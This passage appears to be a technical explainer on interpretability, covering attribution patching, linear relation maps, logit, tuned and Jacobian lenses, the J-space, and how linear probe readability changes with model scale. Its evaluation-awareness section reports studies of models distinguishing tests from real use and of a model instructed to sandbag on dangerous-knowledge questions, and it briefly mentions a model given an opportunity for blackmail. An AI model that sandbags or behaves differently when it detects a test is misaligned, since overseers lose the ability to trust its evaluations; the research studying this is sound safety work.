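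Every activation needs its own run, so testing all 640 residual-stream activations of a 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model takes 640 runs. Testing individual neurons takes far more. Attribution patching estimates the results from derivatives instead. Let m be the output of interest, such as the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris". If h is the activation in the first run and h* the one in the second, then

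m(h*) − m(h) ≈ (h* − h) · ∇m(h)

where ∇m(h) is the gradient, the vector of derivatives of m with respect to each entry of h. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every activation, so two ordinary runs and one backward pass yield all 640 estimates. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, place attribution patching in a large family of methods that use Jacobians at a single input, including some that trace circuits.

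Like any first-order Taylor expansion, these estimates can be inaccurate for large changes. For example, an attention head might choose between two positions whose scores differ by 6. Softmax over two scores is a sigmoid of their difference, so the head gives 99.75% of its attention to the higher-scoring position. If a patch makes the scores equal, about half of the attention moves to the other position, but the gradient predicts a shift of only 1.5 percentage points, so attribution patching would rate an important activation as nearly irrelevant.

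Small errors can also become large relative to the net effect when an activation affects the output through two routes that nearly cancel. If the true effects are +1.0 and −0.9, the net effect is 0.1, and overestimating the first by 10% doubles the estimated net effect to 0.2.

Researchers can catch false positives by running real patches on the activations with the largest estimates. They are less likely to catch false negatives, since they have no reason to test an activation whose estimate is near zero. Another remedy, which takes more compute, is to average the slope over several points between h and h*. For the sigmoid, the average slope between 0 and 6 is 0.083, and multiplying it by the step of 6 gives the correct change of 0.50.

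### One map for one kind of fact

An expansion around one input might still work for other inputs if the network treats them all similarly. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, using facts that share a relation, such as the instrument a musician plays. A model should complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" and "Carol Jantsch plays the" with "tuba". They asked whether one linear map could take the intermediate-layer activation at the end of each musician's name to the final activation from which the model predicts the instrument.

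To build the map, they computed the Jacobian for eight example facts and averaged the results. If s is the activation for the subject, the approximation is

F(s) ≈ βWs + b

where F is the model's own computation, W is the average Jacobian, and b is the average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ over the examples. The factor β is larger than 1. Hernandez and colleagues added it because W underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another, which they linked to layer normalisation. Without such a factor, the average answer for the examples tends to dominate, and the map gives much the same answer for every subject.

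They tested the maps on GPT-J, an open language model, with 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, keeping only facts that the model got right. A map is faithful for a subject if it yields the same first token as the full model. They found maps that were faithful for most subjects in 48% of the relations, but found no such map for the rest, including the relation between companies and their chief executives.

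Maps built from the subject's initial embedding did much worse, so the successful maps must rely on something the earlier layers add beyond the identity of the words. Decoding s directly, adding a constant vector to it, and fitting a regression to the same eight examples also worked less well. The maps could also guide interventions. The researchers approximately inverted W to calculate how to change the activation for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar".

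The failures are harder to interpret. Hernandez and colleagues take them as a sign that the model retrieves some facts nonlinearly. This is plausible, but they estimated each map from only eight facts, and another linear map might have done better than the average Jacobian.

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) investigated why linear maps work better for some relations than others in OLMo-3-7B, a more recent open model. Their maps agreed with the model for 87.5% of capital cities and 7.5% of people's fathers. They then tried to predict this agreement, or faithfulness, without using the relation. For each subject, they took Jacobians on the neutral prompt "{} is known for", using other subjects of the same type, and checked how highly the resulting map ranked the model's eventual answer. Across 28 relations, this ranking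 had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. A linear map therefore seems to work best when the subject's activation already represents the answer prominently, even when the prompt doesn't specify the relation.

Part of the variation comes from the number of possible answers. Maps for the gender of a first name did better than the ranking predicted, probably because there are only two answers. Maps for fathers, mothers and chief executives, which have hundreds of possible answers, did worse. Scoring only the first token also inflates some results. When asked where people had studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always gave this token would be 59% faithful without distinguishing between the people. So the share of relations that pass a threshold is a rough guide to how much of the model's factual recall is linear.

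### Reading intermediate layers as words

Methods called lenses also use linear approximation, to turn an intermediate activation into a list of words. Each lens replaces the remaining layers with a linear map and passes the result through the model's output matrix.

| Lens | Map in place of the remaining layers | Source of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None (the activation stays as it is) | No fitting |
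| Tuned lens | A matrix and a constant for each layer | Training to match the model's final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | A matrix for each layer | Derivatives averaged over many prompts |

The logit lens assumes that all layers represent concepts in the same way as the last one. This is reasonable near the end of the network, since layers add to the residual stream and the last few additions may change it little. The assumption holds less well in earlier layers. The tuned lens corrects for differences between layers, but it is trained to match the model's final prediction.

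Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. For layer ℓ, the map is

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same or a later position t′. The average E runs over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, sampled from text similar to the model's training data. The lens then gives the scores

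lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where W_U is the output matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. Unlike the full Taylor expansion, this formula has no constant term, so it leaves out whatever the model would say regardless of the activation.

Averaging over 1,000 unrelated prompts should mostly remove effects that depend on one particular prompt. For example, strengthening the concept "spider" in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" would make "8" more likely, but only because the prompt is about legs. In a prompt about silk, it would favour other words. The averaging leaves the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, such as the word "spider" for the concept "spider".

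Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on a similar prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", in Gemma-3-4b, an open Google model with 34 layers. In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gave possible next words such as "been" and "not", and "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24. Words for body parts, such as "legs" and "claws", then replaced it.

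The tuned lens has a different problem. Gurnee and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt that required thinking of Mars to answer "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onward. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's matrix left activations nearly unchanged, and almost all of the lens's advantage in prediction came from its constant term, which is the same for every input.

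Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the difference between regression and derivatives in a collection of invited responses by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Regression learns which final activations tend to follow from an intermediate one, so its prediction includes inferences that the model has not yet computed. If a representation of Mars usually leads to "red", regression will learn to map Mars to "red". A derivative describes only the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to set off those further steps. Ignoring the effects of larger changes causes errors in attribution patching, but it is useful here because it keeps later inferences out of the readout.

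The best lens depends on the purpose. The tuned lens predicts the model's next token best at every layer, while the Jacobian lens is worse at this than the logit lens through most of the network. To measure how well each lens recovers intermediate steps, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The Jacobian lens performed best on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the tuned lens, because two sets took the readout just before a full stop or a line break, where predicting the next token reveals nothing about the concept.

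Nanda also points out that much of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens. Versions restricted to one position did only slightly better than the logit lens in these tests. The size of the corpus matters less, since the Jacobian lens beat both alternatives with as few as ten prompts.

### From the lens to the J-space

The Jacobian lens assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so almost any activation can be written as a combination of these directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many directions a combination may use. They define the J-space as the set of activations that are a sum of at most k of these directions with non-negative weights, where k is usually no more than 25. They chose 25 because about that many directions were active at once in the middle layers. They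 counted a direction as active if adding it improved the reconstruction of the activation more than adding a random direction would.

The J-space is not a linear subspace, because the sum of two of its members can need 50 directions. Finding the combination of directions that best fits an activation requires a search, so this step is nonlinear even though the directions come from a linear map. The part of an activation inside the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

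That small part has a large effect on some tasks. In the spider example, the researchers swapped the activation's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps on 50 questions with one unspoken intermediate step. The answer changed as intended in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

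A success rate of this kind does not show that the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation, so the team tested this using directions found without the lens. For each intermediate concept, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the concepts, much like the difference of class means used for probes. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed 61% of the answers as intended, while swapping the remainder changed 28%. When they also held the concept's J-space components at their original values, so that later layers could not restore them, the figure for the remainder fell to 6%.

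In a broader experiment, the researchers removed J-space content regardless of concept by ablating the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a band of layers. They compared three bands on fourteen tasks and called ablation across the widest band "heavy ablation".

| Task | Effect of J-space ablation on Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Questions with an unspoken intermediate step | From near-perfect accuracy to nearly zero under heavy ablation |
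| Analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets, decoding a cipher | Well below the normal score of the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
| MMLU, sentiment, grammatical acceptability, finding an answer in a passage | Little or none, even under heavy ablation |
| School mathematics with written working | Much smaller than when the model had to answer directly |

The model also kept writing fluently, and at most positions in ordinary text its predictions changed much less than on the questions with an intermediate step. In a separate test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage. When asked for an author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. They conclude that routine language processing mostly bypasses the J-space, while reasoning with unwritten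 intermediate steps depends on it. The result for mathematics fits this view, since a model that writes down its intermediate results can rely less on holding them internally.

The experiment's design may exaggerate the contrast. The researchers did not ablate directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, because they wanted to disrupt its reasoning but not its ability to name an answer. This rule protects the most relevant concept in ordinary text, where it is often the next word itself, but usually not an unspoken intermediate step. The rule can't explain all of the differences, because sentiment classification and analogies had very different results under it.

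### What the Jacobian lens can miss

In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens produces mostly noise. The model may not yet have formed concepts that can be put into words, or the average Jacobian may be a poor approximation when so many layers lie between the activation and the output. Gurnee and colleagues cannot fully separate these explanations.

The vocabulary also limits the lens, because each direction corresponds to one token. "Blackmail" spans several tokens, so when the model read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the lens showed only "black". The researchers built an extension that averages activations from passages leading up to a chosen word. It recovered longer words, but sometimes skipped to the final answer, as the tuned lens does. Even a clear readout is an unordered list. If it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader can guess how they are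 related, but the lens does not represent the relation.

Nanda and two collaborators repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using an average over 25 prompts. The lens recovered intermediate concepts in tasks with translation and spelling mistakes, and swapping concepts in the translation task changed the output. The rhyme and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of errors in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the result gives little evidence that Qwen used the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris were already linearly related.

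He nevertheless finds the evidence for an internal working memory convincing. He considers the Jacobian lens an easy but imperfect way to reach it, and more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The other responses mostly address the study's comparison with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when many specialised brain processes gain access to it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark. Researchers from Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies possible consciousness in AI systems, consider the case for a workspace inconclusive.

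Gurnee and colleagues studied large, fully trained models and do not know whether the J-space appears gradually or abruptly during training, or how it changes with model size. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, provide some evidence about size. They computed Jacobian lenses for 23 language models from five families, with between 160 million and 32 billion parameters, and compared how each model arranges the directions for the same 1,456 words. On a scale where unrelated arrangements score 0 and matching ones score 1, agreement between families averaged 0.78 in late layers. Within families, agreement rose with size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off. Much of the agreement is already present in the output matrices, which score 0.64 on their own. Models with similar arrangements may still differ in how well they use intermediate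 concepts to reason.

### An exact linear map for every input

The methods described so far use one map for many inputs, which introduces some error. Computing a new map for each input avoids nearly all of this error. Gurnee and colleagues describe recent work that writes a model's entire computation on a given input as one linear map of the input embeddings. This map reproduces the model's output for that input exactly.

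The method works because many of the nonlinear steps in a transformer multiply a vector by factors that depend on the input. Attention multiplies values by attention weights. Layer normalisation divides by a number that measures the spread of the activation. The nonlinear functions in many recent models multiply each number by a gate between 0 and 1. If we record these factors during a run and then treat them as constants, only multiplications by fixed numbers and additions remain. In a model without constant terms, the output is therefore

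f(x) = A(x)x

where the matrix A(x) contains the recorded factors. Researchers can compute A(x) by differentiating the network while holding the factors fixed, which gives a "detached Jacobian". Rounding in the computer's arithmetic can still introduce tiny errors.

The model is still not linear, because the matrix A(x) changes with x, while a linear function uses the same matrix for every input. For example, if we write f(x) = x² as x · x and freeze the first factor at x = 3, the map becomes "multiply by 3". This gives the correct value of 9 at x = 3, but at x = 4 it gives 12 instead of 16. The frozen map also mispredicts small changes. From x = 3 to x = 3.1, the function rises by 0.61. The derivative at x = 3, which is 6, predicts a rise of 0.6, while the frozen map predicts 0.3.

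A linear map that is exact at one input is also easy to construct. For any nonzero vector x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/(x · x) maps x to y, whatever process produced y. The detached Jacobian is more informative because it comes from the model's own weights and can divide an output into contributions from each input token. But these contributions treat the attention weights and gates as fixed, so they leave out how the model computed those weights and gates. That computation may be the most interesting part, for example when a model attends to a different word because of a "not" earlier in the sentence.

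An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that the computation is not linear across inputs. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the embedding of the country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. A linear or affine map would turn a 30/70 mixture of inputs into a 30/70 mixture of outputs. Activations in the early layers behaved roughly like this. From about 38% of the way through the network, activations stayed close to the activation for one country and switched sharply to the other once the mixture passed a threshold. A linear approximation made on one side of the threshold would not predict the switch.

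### How linear is a single layer?

In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024) collected activations before and after each layer in models from several families, including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM, and fitted the best linear map from the first set to the second. Their linearity score, the share of the variance that the map explains, was about 0.99. This seems to suggest that transformer layers are almost linear.

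Most of this score comes from the residual stream. A layer's output is h + u, where h is the incoming activation and u is the layer's own contribution, so a linear map can reproduce h perfectly by copying it. Suppose u is a tenth as long as h and perpendicular to it. The squared length of u is then 1% of h's, so a map that copies h and ignores u leaves about 1% of the output's squared length unexplained and scores about 0.99, even if u is completely unpredictable.

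Razzhigaev and colleagues recognised this. When they removed the residual part and compared h with u alone, the scores fell, which they attributed to the small size of the layers' contributions. A more informative test is to replace a layer with its linear approximation and run the model. They found that replacing some of the most linear layers, or removing them, did not noticeably harm performance. But if a model works about as well without a layer, a successful linear replacement mainly shows that the layer was not essential.

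Small contributions also add up. If each of 32 layers adds a vector a tenth as long as the original activation, and these vectors are perpendicular to it and to one another, together they account for about 24% of the squared length of the final activation. Every layer can therefore score 0.99 even when the change across the whole network is large and nonlinear. The score also weights variation by its size, but the ablation experiments on the J-space show that a part of the activation with less than a tenth of the variance can determine whether a model answers a question correctly.

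## Does information become linearly readable gradually or suddenly as models grow?

Researchers can test whether a jump in test scores reflects a change inside the model by training the same kind of probe on models of several sizes and comparing its accuracy with that of the models' own answers. The most direct comparison of this kind is a 2026 master's thesis from Kennesaw State University. Its author screened 65 tasks in each of eight families of open models for abrupt gains in accuracy from one size to the next. She or he then selected 27 MMLU subjects that all eight families shared (216 combinations of family and subject) and trained linear probes on every layer of 37 checkpoints (here, models of different sizes).

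Decodable information, summed over the layers, rose with accuracy in many cases, but how closely the two tracked each other varied by family. Where accuracy jumped strongly, information became decodable at an earlier relative depth in the larger model, while the strongest signal moved to later layers. These changes tended to occur between the same two model sizes as the jump in accuracy. Where accuracy rose smoothly, probes sometimes found a signal in a few layers, but not the broad late-layer signal that accompanied strong jumps.

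This is some evidence that the jumps are not only a product of scoring. However, the 37 checkpoints in eight families average fewer than five sizes per family, so a jump can fall into only three or four intervals. Two unrelated jumps would land in the same interval more than a quarter of the time. The signal in late layers is also less surprising because the output layer is linear, so a probe for the correct option will do well in the last layers of any model that answers correctly. The earlier onset is more informative because it does not follow from the correct answer in the same way.

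### Three curves from the same four models

Researchers who train their own models can keep the training data the same at every size. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four transformers from scratch on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia and tested whether the models represent who did what to whom. Each test item pairs a question, such as "Who took a walk?", with a sentence, such as "The dog took a long walk in the park". One linear function of the activations scores each token as the possible start of the answer, and a second scores it as the possible end. The F1 score measures how well the predicted words overlap with the correct ones.

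The table compares three models: an untrained model, whose transformer layers keep their random initial weights; a frozen model, whose layers are pre-trained and then held fixed; and a fine-tuned model, in which all the weights can change. The last column gives the frozen model's gain over the untrained model as a fraction of the fine-tuned model's gain over the same baseline.

| Parameters without embeddings | Untrained layers | Frozen layers | Full fine-tuning | Share |
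|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 0.60 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.51 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 0.47 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 0.47 |

The frozen score rises gradually and begins to level off. The share falls because the gain from fine-tuning grows faster than the gain from pre-training, not because larger models contain less readable information. Pre-training adds about 12 points in the smallest model and 19 in the largest, while fine-tuning adds another 8 and 21.

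The frozen condition is not quite a linear probe, because Griffiths and Musolesi also trained the embeddings of all tokens along with the two linear functions. They did this because a separator token stands between the question and the sentence, and the models had not been trained with it in that role. In the smallest model, these embeddings contain almost 4 million parameters, about ten times as many as the frozen layers. Training can therefore adapt the input to whatever the frozen layers compute. The same is true of the untrained model, which makes it a fair baseline, but pre-trained layers may be easier to adapt to even if they do not already represent the answer.

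Griffiths and Musolesi ran two stricter tests. In one, they let only the separator's embedding change. In the other, they trained probes on each layer of the original models without changing any embeddings.

| Parameters without embeddings | Gain over untrained layers, only separator trainable | Best layer, no embeddings trainable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | −0.5 | 17.2 |
| 3.2 million | +0.5 | 22.5 |
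| 18.9 million | +2.7 | 26.3 |
| 56.7 million | +3.6 | 30.8 |

The layer probes improve by about 4 to 5 points at every step, but the gains in the middle column are statistically significant only for the two larger models. Taken alone, the middle column could suggest that the ability emerges between 3 and 19 million parameters, but this threshold is probably an artifact of the test. Griffiths and Musolesi attribute the null results in the smaller models to a bottleneck, since a single trainable token has to carry all the information about the task format through two or four layers.

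All four models are tiny. The largest has about two thirds as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, and it was still improving when training stopped. Its training text contained about 1.8 tokens per parameter, compared with the roughly 20 that a well-known scaling study recommends. The emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues described appeared in models with billions of parameters, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether readability changes abruptly at that scale.

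### Single neurons, maps and truth

Earlier work had found that different features change differently as models grow. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measured how many neurons a linear probe needs to read a feature by restricting each probe to at most k neurons in an MLP block, with k as low as 1. They tested more than 100 features, including the language of a text and the occupation of a named person, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI trained these models on the same collection of text.

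On average, larger models concentrated features in fewer neurons. But some features acquired a dedicated neuron only at a certain size, others split into more specific features, and many stayed the same or changed with no clear pattern. A dedicated neuron can appear suddenly even if the feature was already linearly decodable in smaller models, because an ordinary probe can combine many neurons. Larger models also have more neurons, so it is easier to find one that fits by chance.

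Griffiths and Musolesi later found the opposite trend for one feature. Ablating neurons that responded to the agent (the person or thing performing an action) lowered performance by 9.4 points in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 but by only 0.8 in the 355-million-parameter version. In Pythia, the drop shrank from 8.3 points at 70 million parameters to about zero at 410 million. Ablating random neurons had almost no effect. An average over 100 features can hide exceptions like this one. Also, ablation tests what a model relies on, which need not change in the same way as what a probe can read.

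Most of these features are categories. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) instead probed for quantities, specifically the coordinates of places and the dates of people, works and events. They gave Llama 2 models only a name, such as "Fenway Park", saved the activation at its last token, and fitted a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. To check for nonlinear structure, they also trained a neural network with 256 hidden neurons. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true values that a probe explains on new data, with the linear probe first and the neural network second.

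| Dataset | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.881 / 0.897 | 0.896 / 0.916 | 0.911 / 0.926 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 / 0.204 | 0.237 / 0.230 | 0.359 / 0.312 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 / 0.746 | 0.806 / 0.808 | 0.885 / 0.884 |
| News headlines | 0.564 / 0.467 | 0.645 / 0.656 | 0.746 / 0.739 |

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda, lists as an open question whether scaling makes representations more or less linear. In these data, scaling seems to do neither. The neural network never beat the linear probe by more than 0.02, and its advantage did not consistently grow or shrink with model size. This comparison is not conclusive. The neural network could in principle imitate the linear probe, but it sometimes did clearly worse, which suggests that it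 was poorly fitted.

The scores improved gradually, but the amount of improvement depended on the measure. Gurnee and Tegmark also calculated a proximity error, which is the share of places predicted to be closer to a place's true location than that place's own prediction. Guessing gives 0.5. For the world map, the error was 0.071 at both 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, although R² rose. When they withheld a whole country from the training data, the errors were 0.170 and 0.164. For New York, about which the smaller models had learned much less, the error with no area withheld fell from 0.331 to 0.262. The larger model probably learned more about obscure places without arranging well-known ones much better.

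Later work has complicated the claim that these quantities lie along straight lines. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reanalysed the data on works and American places in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. It fitted several curved functions of the release date, each linearly predictable from the activations, and combined them into a curve in activation space. A linear probe still scores well if the curve runs mostly in one direction. The analysis covers only one model size, so we do not know whether the curve becomes straighter or more bent in larger models.

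In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) drew on visualisations, probes and interventions to conclude that language models represent the truth of statements linearly "at scale". They recommended "mass-mean" probes, which use the difference of class means. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) may help explain why a linear representation of truth might depend on scale. Its one-layer transformer first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false statements along a linear boundary, which helped it predict text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements. This result concerns training time rather than model size, but if large models learn in the same order, a model that knows few facts would have little to build a truth direction from.

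### Problem difficulty in 60 models

With only three sizes, as in Llama 2, almost any increase looks gradual. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, used 60 models. They trained linear probes to predict the difficulty of 500 problems per dataset from the activations at the end of the prompt. The difficulty ratings came from people's success rates for competition mathematics and programming, and from language models' success rates for a set of school mathematics problems. They scored the probes by the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

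To describe the effect of size, Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a power law to the remaining gap:

1 − ρ = C · N^(−α)

Here ρ is the correlation of the best probe, N is the number of parameters, and C and α are constants. The exponent α was 0.066 for programming, 0.045 for competition mathematics, and 0.020 for school mathematics. These effects are small. With an exponent of 0.045, a model with ten times as many parameters has a gap about 10% smaller.

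The correlations for competition mathematics ranged from 0.82 to 0.89, but the fitted curve explains only part of this range. It predicts that a hundredfold increase in size would raise a correlation of 0.82 to only about 0.85. Size explained 40% of the variance in the logarithm of the gap for competition mathematics and 12% for school mathematics, so differences between models of similar size matter too. On programming problems, for example, specialised fine-tuning lowered the correlation by up to 0.06 in some models with 32 billion parameters and slightly raised it in some with 7 billion.

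The trend is consistent with gradual improvement, but the fit cannot establish this because a power law is smooth even if the data are not. A line fitted to 60 models from many families can also hide an abrupt change within one family.

### Evaluation awareness

Disagreement over how linear readability changes with model size is clearest for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. This ability matters for safety because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it than in real use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, probed for it in the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each prompt in their main dataset contains a question, such as whether the model is aware of being tested, followed by answer (A) or (B). The probe direction is the mean activation for answers that indicate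 a test minus the mean for answers that indicate real use. They score a new prompt by averaging the projections of its token activations onto this direction.

On 400 prompts from another dataset, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction in the same layer scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584, and the number of special characters 0.598. Prompt length or special characters alone therefore don't explain the probe's score, but some differences in topic and style still could. The probe labelled prompts as tests 94% of the time in one test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but only 37% of the time in another deception dataset.

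These results do not show that the direction controls behaviour. When the team told the model to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt to suggest real deployment recovered 83%.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to models from 270 million to 70 billion parameters and reported a power law, which they suggested could forecast evaluation awareness in future models. However, the evidence within each family is limited. The paper refers to 15 models but names only ten in the four families of its main analysis: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS model. The analysis also left out the Qwen models, which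 did not follow the trend. The researchers cited unusual patterns across layers and earlier reports that Qwen had seen benchmark questions during training. For GPT-OSS, the result depended substantially on the template used to format the conversation.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the experiment with more model sizes per family and added Qwen 2.5 back. Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test or from real use.

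| Model | Parameters (billions) | Best AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
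| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

As model size increased, the probe's score went up and down in Qwen and fell steadily in Gemma. The highest score came from one of the smallest models. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, so the difference between the two largest Qwen models could easily be due to chance. The drop from 3 to 7 billion parameters and the decline in Gemma are probably too large to be due to chance. Two checks showed no sign that the models had memorised the benchmark. These results contradict a universal power law, but they do not directly refute the earlier measurements, which came from different versions of Gemma and Llama.

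Manek suggests that larger models may encode evaluation context more abstractly and make it available earlier, but the method points to a less interesting explanation. Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 means the first layer, and Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention block. In the first layer, the activation at an answer token, such as "A" or "B", is therefore just that token's embedding. The probe direction can then reflect only the difference between the two answer tokens, and projecting a prompt onto it amounts to a weighted count of the prompt's words. If this reading of the method is right, the score of 0.754 shows that the two groups of prompts differ enough in their words for a direction unrelated to evaluation to separate them. It cannot show that the model recognises a test. Random directions, with the best layer chosen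 in the same way, would be a useful control at every model size.

A probe's AUROC also isn't directly comparable with how well a model answers. An AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to an accuracy of only about 72% if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Even allowing for this, the probe's score is a poor predictor of whether a model will identify a test when asked. The Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters answered at chance level while their probes did fairly well, and the smallest Gemma answered better than any other model.

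*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern. Its probes for six properties, including evaluation awareness, perceived risk and the expertise of the audience, had an average accuracy of 0.63 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.85 at 14 billion, and 1.00 at both 30 and 235 billion. The paper describes 14 billion as a threshold, but it tested no model between 0.6 and 14 billion, so accuracy could also have risen steadily. A Llama 4 model reached only 0.74, and the paper concludes that size alone is not enough. The perfect accuracy on all six properties may also reflect differences in format, which were enough on their own to produce perfect accuracy in the study of reasoning types by Sahoo and colleagues.

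### A change in geometry at a certain width

The clearest sign of a threshold comes from measuring distances between activations rather than from a probe. The output matrix responds to some directions in activation space more than to others. In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (ICML 2026), Xu tested whether the distances in a layer match this readout subspace better than they match random subspaces of the same size. They did in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and in three models from other families. At its peak, the match was between 9 and 24 standard deviations better than for random subspaces.

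In Pythia models with up to 1,024 dimensions, this alignment gradually disappeared from the late layers during training, even as the models' predictions improved. Models with at least 2,048 dimensions kept it. There is no Pythia model between these widths, so the change with width could be sharp or gradual.

Two models in the suite help separate the effects of width and depth. As *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) points out, the model with 1 billion parameters has 16 layers of width 2,048, while the next smaller model has 24 layers of width 1,024. The larger model is shallower but wider, and it is among those that keep the alignment, which suggests that width matters more than depth here. The evidence is imperfect because EleutherAI also trained the larger model with a different number format.

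Small models can lose alignment without losing the information. Xu traces the loss to a few dominant directions that move away from the readout subspace, and removing those directions restores the alignment. A linear probe can achieve something similar by giving those directions little weight, as logistic regression did with the irrelevant variation in the film reviews. So the geometry of a layer can change at a certain width without a jump in what a probe can read.

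### How width and sample size change the curve

Width also affects linear probes directly, because a probe on a wider model has more numbers to combine. Suppose that two classes differ in every dimension by a twentieth of a standard deviation, and that the noise in each dimension is independent. With d dimensions and perfect knowledge of the class averages, a linear probe has an accuracy of

Φ(0.05 · √d / 2)

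where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a width of 1,024, this is 79%. At 4,096, it is 95%, although no single dimension has become more informative.

The outcome differs if the wider model spreads the same total signal over more dimensions. The number of training examples also matters, because a probe that uses the difference of class means has to estimate those means from data. The table gives approximate accuracies on new examples under these assumptions.

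| Training examples | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096, same signal per dimension | Width 4,096, same total signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 61% | 70% | 56% |
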